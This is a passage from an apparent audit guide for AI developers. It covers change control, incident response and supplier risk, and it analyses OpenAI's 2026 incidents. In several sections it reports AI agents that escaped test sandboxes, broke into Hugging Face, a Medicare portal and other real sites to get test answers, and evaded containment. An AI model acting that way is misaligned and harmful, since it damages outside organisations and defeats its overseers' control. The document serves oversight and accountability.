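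They then match changes to approvals, starting from the log of what went live. The log has to include prompts, default settings, feature flags, traffic rules and training rewards as well as code. Anthropic's traffic change of 29 August was an ordinary adjustment that few people would have considered a change to the model.

To find out who can edit a prompt alone, the auditors ask an engineer to try making a harmless edit without a reviewer on a test copy of the system. They repeat the test for every way of changing the prompt, including through the code that assembles it and through emergency accounts. A written policy requiring review is not evidence that nobody can edit the prompt alone, because xAI had a review process when somebody bypassed it.

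The auditors time a rollback from the decision until every server runs the old version. OpenAI needed about a day for GPT-4o, partly to keep the service stable, and the board should know whether a rollback would still take that long. The test should cover every model and product that received the change. Anthropic undid its faulty code for one model on 4 September 2025 but for another only on 12 September, after users had complained about that one too. When xAI froze Grok's account on X, people could still use the chatbot in private, the television station KEYT reported.

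The last test is whether the developer told users about the change. An unannounced change in behaviour, or silent update, can hurt even a customer who has checked a model carefully. An insurer that tested a model in March for sorting claims may not know that it is relying on a different version in April. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The auditors compare the log of live changes with the public notices and look at what each notice contains. In a forum thread titled *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a reply mentioned that OpenAI had released a fix, and a user had to ask when. OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) records that xAI attributed a fault in August 2026 to a temporary bug, an explanation that doesn't let customers work out which results to recheck.

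The speed of disclosure matters too. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic told users on its status page that it had found the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025). Announcing every edit would bury the important ones, and details about safeguards could help attackers. A workable rule is to announce any change that measurably alters answers, with its date and known side effects.

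### Which changes go back to the release gate

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Taken literally, that would require the company's leaders to review every edited sentence in a prompt. A narrower rule would return a change to the release gate only if the change could invalidate the evidence behind the last approval.

| Change | Example | Check before it goes live | Back to the gate? |
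|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Capability, safety and behaviour tests on the final combined version | Yes |
| More tools, access or reasoning time than the evaluators tested | A chatbot gains the ability to run programs | Capability tests with the additions | Yes |
| Removal or narrowing of a safeguard | The software flag that left Anthropic's contractors without filters | Test of the safeguard on every route | Yes |
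| Prompt edit, or a setting within the tested range | Grok's edits; Claude Code's shorter replies | Second person's approval and automated behaviour tests | Only if a test result crosses a set limit |
| Servers, chips and traffic rules | Claude, August 2025 | Same questions on every type of server | Only if the answers differ materially |

The gate need not include a full review every time. For a modest retraining, the evaluators can run the important tests on the old and new versions and do a full review only if the new one has moved towards a threshold.

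Small edits can add up. Suppose each prompt edit is allowed to lower the model's refusal rate for dangerous requests by at most one percentage point. Twenty edits that each lower it by half a point would all pass, but together they would lower it by ten points. The auditors should therefore check that staff compare the live system with last week's version and also, at least every three months, with the version that last passed the gate.

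This rule would have required the GPT-4o update to go through the gate again, but not Grok's prompt edits, although those edits did more obvious harm. That is acceptable only if the automated tests can block an edit. A test that posted extremist messages to Grok and checked the replies would probably have caught the July fault within minutes.

### The cost of approving small edits

Product managers will object that approval slows repairs, and they have evidence. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, studied more than a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. Firms that frequently released small changes had fewer failures than those with long release cycles. Major changes caused an incident 3.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for all changes, even though firms scrutinised them more. The boards that reviewed major changes approved over 90 percent of them,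 and some rejected none all year.

These figures are a reason to doubt that another committee would help. They don't prove that approval is useless, because major changes are more complex, and better-run firms may both release often and fail less. But suppose a developer makes 60 prompt edits a month and a committee meets weekly to approve them. About 14 would go live at once, and if answers got worse, staff would have to work out which one was responsible. Having one reviewer and an hour of automated tests for each edit would keep the changes separate.

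Testing for longer doesn't make up for poor tests either. Anthropic tried the instruction about shorter replies internally for several weeks and found nothing wrong because its tests were too narrow. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, removes lines one at a time to measure their effect, and releases riskier changes gradually. Automated testing on that scale also suits how quickly developers release whole models.

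Emergency edits need a faster approval route. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt late on a Sunday night, waiting for a committee would have prolonged the harm. One approver and a short test are enough if someone reviews the edit the next working day and decides whether it should stay. Auditors could use the exceptions log to check how often staff use this route. Emergency changes made up 3 to 5 percent of the total in the FCA's sample but almost 20 percent at some firms. A high share can mean that old systems keep breaking or that staff have found a way to avoid approval.

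### Rating changes to models in use

**Worst credible harm** is high for ordinary edits and very high for those that can weaken a safeguard. A fault in a chatbot's behaviour can reach hundreds of millions of people within a day, and GPT-4o's encouragement of impulsive actions could have led someone in distress to serious harm. An edit that switches off a filter can leave a capable model open to people planning an attack, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

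The live system changes daily, often several times a day. An annual audit can examine the change process, but the comparison between live and approved configurations has to run continuously.

Assurance over these changes is weak because outside evaluators mostly test a model before release, and the public accounts of what went wrong come from the developers themselves, usually after users complained. xAI publishes Grok's prompts, so outsiders can check the official text but not what Grok receives. The audit unit should start by listing every route through which staff or software can change what a model receives.

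## OpenAI's 2026 incidents: detection, escalation and disclosure

When a control over a model fails, someone at the developer has to notice, judge how serious the failure is, stop it and warn whoever it affects. Part of this work is what auditors call escalation, or passing a problem to someone with the authority to act on it. Outsiders rarely learn how long these steps take, but in 2026 OpenAI, an Australian parliamentary inquiry and California's attorney general published enough dates to work it out for several failures at OpenAI.

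### Hugging Face: the alerts before the break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to their tests. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, said that the company had detected the intrusion itself and was still assessing whether it affected customers' data. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

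The other dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to a hacking test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and staff shut it down |
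| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert starts an investigation, and staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach, tells Hugging Face and starts containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

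OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm twice before the break-in, so detection was not the main weakness. On 27 June the responders traced the activity to the right test, but the people who could have worked out what was happening lacked the information. OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message exchange or understand its significance, although another team had seen it in May.

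Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless that OpenAI continued testing after detecting the behaviour, and sent the company 16 questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). The on-call staff have a partial defence, because they were looking at a test in which agents were supposed to attack computers, and aggressive behaviour can look like the test working. An auditor would therefore ask what the response plan required them to do when an agent left its permitted area on 27 June. If the plan didn't cover this, they broke no rule, and the finding should be assigned to whoever owned the plan. In August, OpenAI promised to develop severity triggers for such behaviour, which suggests that it had no clear ones in June.

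Neither of the August reports explains that decision. OpenAI limited its report to technical lessons and was still reviewing how its staff respond to such incidents. The outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers the agents' conduct from 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out both the signs in May and the response after the break-in. Internal auditors could interview the on-call staff and read the ticket from 27 June, including any message in which somebody asked whether to stop.

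According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI says it learned from an alert raised by its own monitoring on 19 July, and that contact with Hugging Face followed. The tickets and emails from those two days would also show which account is right.

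### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

OpenAI discovered the breach when it searched old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search went back to November 2025. The Australian side of the timeline comes from government emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* report that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. They also report that on 10 September the company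 emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at its address for security tips from the public.

Nobody there saw the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the response "was not good enough". He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that staff chose the address because they saw "a technical situation" and looked for technical contacts. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have found the breach without the email.

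OpenAI waited at least four weeks after documenting the breach to warn the agency. A few days' wait for facts is reasonable, because a vague warning can send the recipient searching for the wrong thing. By October, OpenAI was telling organisations before it fully understood an incident, and it had warned the government of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours. The comparison is a little unfair, since a live alarm is easier to handle than a backlog from months of old runs, but a one-paragraph warning in August would have let the agency close the portal a month earlier.

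### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia because of messages about violence. Staff considered telling the Canadian police but decided against it because the company's rule required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI then contacted the police and found that the attacker had opened a second account after the first was closed. It later loosened its criteria for referring users to the police and acknowledged that it would have reported the account under the new criteria.

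Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack. Staff seem to have followed the rule, so an audit in late 2025 that tested only compliance would have passed the case.

A better test would be to give an outside specialist in threat assessment a sample of accounts that the company had closed for violent content, without revealing which ones it reported to the police. If the specialist would have reported several accounts that staff did not, the threshold is too high. The auditors should also ask how many referrals the police found baseless, because a low threshold exposes private conversations and can send officers to the home of someone writing a crime novel. Finally, they should check how many people banned for violent content came back under another account.

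### Measuring the delays

Response teams usually report how long they take to detect a problem and to notify the people affected. The table gives these times for OpenAI's two breaches.

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the breach to detection by OpenAI | 8 days | Up to 55 days |
| From detection to notice to the organisation | 1 day | At least 4 weeks |
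| From the start of the breach to notice | 9 days | 83 days |
| From the first sign that staff saw to containment | 55 days | No public date for the first sign |

Counts of 84 days between the Medicare breach and the email use the American date for the breach, 18 June, and the Australian date for the email, 10 September. In Australia the breach happened early on 19 June, so the gap is 83 days. The audit unit should convert all dates to one time zone before comparing them with a deadline.

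By the usual measures, OpenAI responded quickly to the Hugging Face incident, giving notice one day after detection, but this counts from the alert on 19 July. Staff had first seen agents online without permission around 26 May, 55 days before containment. A manager who chooses the starting point can make almost any response look good. The auditors should start the clock when any employee or monitor first recorded a sign of the problem, whether or not anybody understood it then.

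They should also time escalation separately, from the first record to when someone with authority to stop the activity learned of it. OpenAI has not published this time for the Medicare breach. An engineer may have documented the breach on 12 August and told an executive that afternoon, or executives may not have heard until September. The first case would call for a rule about notifying outsiders, and the second for a rule about notifying executives.

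A single total response time can hide progress as well as delay. California alleges that in the escape of 20 September, which preceded OpenAI's training pause, staff or monitors noticed the agent within minutes. But the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing escapes but was still slow to stop a run. The auditors would want to know when a person first received the alert, because the 30 minutes allowed under the August rules start then.

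### Checking severity ratings

The rating that staff give an incident in its first hour often decides whether anyone senior hears about it, and staff are likely to base that rating on the harm already done. The alert on 27 June showed that the test environment was failing to contain the agents, but no outsider was known to have suffered harm, so letting the test continue could seem sensible. Each incident therefore needs two ratings, one for the harm so far and one for the harm that could follow if the same control failed at a worse moment. The higher rating should determine whom staff notify.

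OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI kept the incident private until outside researchers published a report in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI distinguished it from the Hugging Face case, which was a security incident with consequences for another company, while the wiki episode looked like a research finding. In both cases, however, agents had written to somebody else's website without permission. If labeling an incident "research" removes it from the response process, auditors have to read the research team's records too.

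To test the ratings, the auditors draw closed incidents at random and ask a qualified person outside the response team to rate them again without seeing the original rating. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company rated 800 incidents as low in a year, and the second reviewer looks at 60 of them and rates nine (15 percent) higher. Allowing for the small sample, between 8 and 26 percent of the 800, or roughly 65 to 210 incidents, were probably rated too low. Even 65 would justify a new rating guide.

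The auditors would then compare the incident log with what the company told outsiders. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of these incidents public. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The gap between the two counts may be compatible with good practice, since losing control of an agent doesn't mean that it broke into anything, and OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations by October. The auditors would check each undisclosed incident for a written reason for keeping it private.

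OpenAI's newer publication rule needs the same scrutiny. An Australian official's email of 18 September cites news coverage in which OpenAI promised to publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. An incident placed in neither category has no deadline. By then, OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for at least five weeks and had not published it.

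### Causes that stay open, and drills

After the compromise on 5 July, OpenAI repaired the weakness it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were online again just after midnight on 8 July. The repair had blocked one way out, but the agents were still seeking answers they could not get by doing the task, and they looked for another route.

OpenAI later named impossible test tasks as one of the causes of the break-in, along with the models' persistence and their messages to each other. An agent with an impossible task had already tried to get out on 8 May. If OpenAI had investigated why, it could have found this cause two months before the break-in. For every serious incident that management has marked as closed, auditors should ask whether the same kind of failure has happened since. They should also find out who approved the restart and what evidence that person saw.

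Containment has to be complete before anybody closes an incident. On 23 July OpenAI's teams reported that they had shut down all work on the family of models involved, but on 29 July they found one more version still running. The company's inventory of model copies, which auditors also need for weight security, would help them check that containment is complete.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is useful evidence, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident, so the auditors would ask someone who had no part in that work to stage a harmless escape attempt that differs from the July one. It would happen on a Sunday night, with only a few senior people told in advance. The auditors would record when the alert reached a person and whether that person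 knew they could stop a costly run without permission.

A second drill would test notification. The auditors would choose an organisation at random, perhaps a hospital abroad, and time how long the incident team takes to find a named person there who can act on a warning. The team would not send a fake warning. In a real incident, notice should count as given only when somebody at the organisation acknowledges it, because an email can sit unread in a shared inbox.

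### Near misses and the empty log

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The US aviation regulator responded by funding a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and close calls, and NASA removes their names before it shares the lessons. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

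People report to NASA because it has no power over their licences. An AI developer could do the same by sending near-miss reports to a team that is outside both research and internal audit and has no say in bonuses or promotions. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) allows anonymous reports and prohibits retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith. California accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, but no court has tested the accusation. Auditors could count the reports from each team and ask staff in an anonymous survey whether they had seen something they did not report.

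An empty incident log more often means that incidents were missed or unreported than that none occurred. In May 2026 METR published a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder reports that the study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, an average of 11 per company. Another developer with similar models and an empty log has probably not looked for such incidents. Anthropic's own list of test escapes would presumably have been empty until late July 2026, when it discovered that its models had broken into real organisations months earlier.

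The auditors can estimate how many events a log is missing by checking it against a separate source, such as network records of blocked attempts to leave a test environment. If staff reported four of the 20 events in that source, the log captures about a fifth of what happens, and a log with 30 entries probably means around 150 events occurred. This assumes that staff are equally likely to report every kind of event. They may be less likely to report embarrassing ones, in which case the true number is higher.

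### Legal reporting deadlines

Three sets of rules require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to a public authority.

| Rule | What developers must report | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Mainly death or injury after a theft of weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get round controls and materially raises that risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
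| New York RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, for signatories | Serious incidents involving the model | After becoming aware: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

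OpenAI argued after the wiki incident that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. The Next Web points out that OpenAI has signed the EU code, whose safety chapter has applied since August 2025. The code probably did not cover the Medicare breach, which took place outside the EU. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also raises the possibility that Europe's rules do not reach an unreleased model like the main one in that attack. If the code did cover the Medicare breach as a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI became aware of it on 12 August, OpenAI had to report it to the EU authorities by 17 August.

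Nobody died or was injured, so SB 53 probably didn't require a report on either breach unless the agents' conduct met the law's narrow test for deception. California based its lawsuit on older laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices. OpenAI has since asked the state to extend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

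These deadlines only cover reports to authorities, so they are a poor guide to what a company owes the organisation its model broke into. The chief audit executive should ask the board to adopt its own rule, for example that the company tells the affected organisation within 48 hours of the first credible evidence. OpenAI gave notice within that time in New South Wales. The public announcement can wait until the organisation has fixed the weakness, so that other attackers don't learn of it first, but the rule should set a latest date for the announcement.

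Each deadline starts from words such as "discovery" or "aware", so the auditors need a dated record like the one they need for Anthropic's determinations about its internal models. They also need to check that an incident changes the company's view of its risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists investigations of serious incidents among the possible sources for its risk assessments. OpenAI published it on 28 May, two days after agents first got online through OpenAI's research systems. An auditor would find the next risk assessment after that date and check whether anyone had told the people who wrote it about the incident.

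### Rating incident response

**Worst credible harm** is very high. The incident team acts after the other controls have failed, and how fast it acts determines how far the damage spreads. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. If agents spent that long inside a hospital network or a power grid, people could die.

Response procedures change over weeks or months. OpenAI rewrote its escalation rules in August, was working on a disclosure framework in September, and was notifying organisations much sooner by October. New York's deadline takes effect in January 2027. The audit unit should stage a drill every quarter and review every serious incident as soon as the company has contained it, while people still remember what they knew.

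The security company CrowdStrike validated key findings of OpenAI's investigation, and the METR and Redwood researchers examined the agents' behaviour, but no outsider has published a review of why staff let the tests continue. The audit unit should begin with the incidents that staff closed without telling anyone senior.

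## Suppliers that can cause or spread a failure: the evaluation contractor Irregular and the data firm Mercor

An incident can also begin at another company, where the developer's incident team has no authority and its monitoring may not reach. Frontier developers buy computing power, training data, software and safety tests from suppliers. In 2026 a fault at one testing contractor let models from four developers break into real organisations. After a break-in at one data supplier, three of the same four developers worried about their training secrets.

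### One contractor, four developers

Irregular, an Israeli security company, builds simulated computer networks and measures how well AI models can attack them. Anthropic was the first customer to disclose that its models had got out of the simulation. Three others followed, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

| Developer | Public from | What its models did, by its own account |
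|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July 2026 | Broke into three organisations |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Broke into a website that shared its name with the fictional target |
| Meta | 5 August | Exploited a flaw in another company's online service |
| Google | 18 September | Entered three companies in May with guessed or publicly posted passwords, and stopped each time |

*Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites an unnamed source who said the model had also changed the hacked company's internal systems. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) asked about Meta's own part, including how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Meta's auditors should ask the same question, because Irregular could not have tested a model without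 safeguards unless somebody at Meta had agreed to it.

Google confirmed its case only after the press found it. According to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which relays The Guardian's reporting, Google saw no need for a public statement because the model did no damage. It had made sure the three companies were told.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the incidents to one test scenario, in which a model helps a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name, and their check for real companies missed a little-known website that already used it. The test environment was also connected to the internet when it should not have been. Most models attacked the simulated company, whose addresses they had been given, but a few targeted the real website. They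 did so in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made the problem hard to spot.

Anthropic's account doesn't fit this well, because it covers three different scenarios and the duplicate name was not a factor in two of them. The Record quotes a critic, Woodward, who objects that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". If only one scenario was faulty, Irregular could fix the problem by disabling it, but if several had an open connection, every scenario needs checking. An auditor at any of the four developers would ask Irregular for a list of the scenarios it ran for that developer, with the network settings of each.

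Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* and said the company had solved the problem the same day. But the earliest break-ins date from April, and Irregular learned of them in late July. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and a customer with a launch date has reason to want a short deadline. If the developer's schedule left no time to test the isolation, a stricter contract with Irregular would not remove the cause.

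### What sharing a contractor does to the risk

Suppose that any testing contractor has a 5 percent chance each year of a fault like this one (the figure is invented). The chance that four developers are all hit in the same year is about 1 in 160,000 if they use four unconnected contractors, but 1 in 20 if they share one. Each developer's own risk is 5 percent either way, so none would notice the difference from its own records.

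Shared mistakes can also distort the evidence developers use to decide on releases. Irregular's results appeared in OpenAI's safety reports on both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra. If its tests were too easy to fail, several developers could underrate their models at once, and comparing results would not reveal the error. An auditor should therefore list Irregular twice in the company's records, as a supplier that can cause harm and as a source of assurance that needs checking. To check that assurance, somebody outside Irregular should repeat a few of its tests.

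Irregular's customers also pay for its assessments. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes this as a general problem with AI evaluators. It reports that California's governor signed two laws in September, one setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and one creating a registry of evaluators.

Sharing a contractor did have one advantage, because one customer's search of its records helped the others. Anthropic told Irregular about the break-ins on 27 July, and Irregular warned OpenAI two days later. But outsiders could not tell how far the fault had spread. On 7 August Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected any other customers, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular later said it had notified all the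 affected developers in late July, so it presumably knew about Google by 7 August. It may have owed Google confidentiality, but a contract can require a supplier to tell every customer about a fault in a shared system without naming the other customers.

### Mercor and the supplier behind the supplier

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, writers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers. Its customers have included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the code was designed to steal login details and was found and removed within hours. But programmers typically download the library millions of times a day, and Mercor said it was one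 of thousands of companies affected.

The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor confirmed the breach but not the gang's claims. No one has publicly established whether the hackers obtained customers' datasets, from which competitors could learn how a developer trains its models.

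Mercor's customers reacted differently. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating, and that a class action covered more than 40,000 people. OpenAI kept its projects running meanwhile, according to Particle.news' *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack*. Either choice could be sensible, depending on what each company had given Mercor. Auditors would want a list of that material, because a developer without one could not judge its exposure without asking the breached supplier.

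LiteLLM may not have been a supplier to any of these developers, but it reached them through Mercor. The auditors can't investigate every program that every supplier uses, but they can ask the few suppliers that hold sensitive material for a list of their software components and run a drill with them. In the drill, the auditors name a library, say that hackers have tampered with it, and time how long the supplier takes to report whether it was affected and to replace its passwords.

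Customers can't count on the market to punish a supplier for a breach. Mercor lost Meta's business because of its breach, but by July it was seeking a valuation of $20 billion, twice its earlier one (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

### Mixpanel, a small supplier with user data

In November 2025 hackers broke into Mixpanel, an analytics company that recorded how people used OpenAI's website for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) reports that they got in with a fraudulent text message. They took names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says they did not get passwords, payment details or conversations. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its suppliers.

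The harm was modest, though criminals could use such details to write convincing fake emails from OpenAI. An auditor would ask why an analytics company needed names and email addresses, since counting how many people click a button requires only a random number for each visitor, and hackers can't steal data the supplier never received. Three weeks later, OpenAI clarified its announcement to say that the breach also affected some ChatGPT users, whom it had already notified.

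### Which suppliers to examine first

An audit unit should rank suppliers by the systems and data they can access, rather than by cost, as purchasing departments often do. Ranking by cost would put the office landlord far above Mixpanel.

| What the supplier can reach | Example | What a failure could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Cloud provider | A thief runs the model without safeguards |
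| A model with reduced safeguards | Irregular | The model attacks outsiders |
| Live systems | Maker of software that runs inside the product | Hackers steal passwords or change what users receive |
| Training data and methods | Mercor | Competitors learn how the developer trains, or somebody plants harmful examples |
| User data | Mixpanel | Criminals deceive or blackmail customers |
| None of these | Office caterer | An ordinary financial loss |

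The second row is easy to leave out because a standard questionnaire covers only the confidential information a supplier holds. Irregular might have been rated low-risk on it, since Anthropic ran its tests on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. The danger came from what the model could do to other people through the supplier's network.

Ranking suppliers makes the work manageable. Suppose a developer has 600 suppliers, of which 40 can reach something in the first five rows and eight can reach weights or a model with reduced safeguards. Reading 40 contracts at half a day each takes 20 working days, and spending two weeks at each of the eight takes another 80, for a total of 100. A supplier's rank also has to change when its work does, since a supplier that began by labelling photographs may later receive users' conversations.

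### What the contract has to allow

Internal auditors can demand records from any department of their own company, but at a supplier they have only the rights in the contract. They start with the top suppliers and look for the following terms:

- **Audit rights.** The developer may inspect the relevant systems and records, including after a serious incident and not only once a year by appointment.
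- **Notice.** The supplier must report an incident within a fixed number of hours, and the contract names the person who receives the report.
- **Subcontractors.** The supplier must disclose them and pass on the same duties. Otherwise, the developer's rights stop at the first company in the chain.
- **Exit.** The supplier returns or deletes the developer's data, and both sides close the accounts. Auditors can pick ten contracts that ended in the past year and look for logins and shared folders that still work.

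Testing contracts need a fifth right. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that if an evaluator discovers months later that it set up a test wrongly, the customer must be able to find out whether its own runs were affected. This is possible only if the evaluator recorded the settings of every run at the time.

The table shows how long three outside organisations took to inform OpenAI, counted from the day each one learned of the problem.

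| Outside organisation | Learned of the problem | Informed OpenAI | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 27 July 2026, from Anthropic | 29 July | 2 days |
| UK AI Security Institute | 28 July 2026 | 3 August | 6 days |
| Mixpanel | 8 or 9 November 2025 | Handed over the affected data on 25 November, after an earlier warning | Up to 17 days for the data |

Irregular has the shortest delay, although its fault went unnoticed the longest. A notice clause would not have helped in the months before anyone knew of the fault, so the contract must also require monitoring that can find such faults.

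The UK institute's case complicates the criteria because the institute had connected its test environment to the internet on purpose, so that models could download tools as a real attacker would. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute found 19 events in which models went beyond their task, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had told the models what they were allowed to do online. The institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour. Lahav also argues that some tests need controlled internet access. A blanket ban would be easier to audit, but it could make a dangerous model look safe. The better criterion is that both sides agree in writing whether the connection is on and which uses are allowed. Whoever checks the environment before a run can then compare it with that agreement.

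Governments have since published guidance that a developer could write into its contracts. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, dated 12 November 2026, recommends passwords that expire quickly and rehearsed emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model, the approach that failed in Irregular's tests. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises ten US practices from October, which include strict lists of permitted network destinations and independent external auditors. All of this guidance is voluntary, so it binds suppliers only if their contracts require it.

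Small contractors may reasonably object that they can't host four customers' auditors and still finish tests in 72 hours. EU rules allow several banks to commission one pooled audit of a supplier they share. Developers could do the same for Irregular, with the auditors giving each company only the findings about its own tests. Lawyers would have to make sure the competitors did not exchange anything else.

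### Cloud providers

Most frontier developers rent at least part of their computing power from a few very large companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These companies often store the model weights too, so they belong in the top row of the ranking. They don't let customers inspect their data centres freely, but offer standard reports by outside auditors instead.

Those reports can replace the developer's own work on matters that are the same for every customer, such as guards at the data centre, the destruction of old disks and background checks on staff. The internal auditors still have to read them, check that they cover the right sites and months, look at the exceptions the outside auditors found, and go through the list of controls that the provider expects the customer to operate. If nobody at the developer operates those controls, the assurance is incomplete. Like other security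 certificates, the reports may also leave out the systems that matter most, such as a computing cluster the provider built for a single developer.

The auditors can test for themselves whether the developer set up its own storage correctly and who holds the keys that decrypt the weights. They can ask for the access log to see which of the provider's administrators have entered the developer's systems. No general report will show any of these things.

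Dependence on the provider is a separate risk. If the provider fails, raises its prices or ends the contract, the developer may be unable to replace it, because few others have enough suitable chips. The auditors could ask staff to move one model to a second provider and record how long it takes until customers can use it. They should not expect the company to be able to move everything. The directors could use the result to judge whether losing the provider would disrupt the company for a week or a year.

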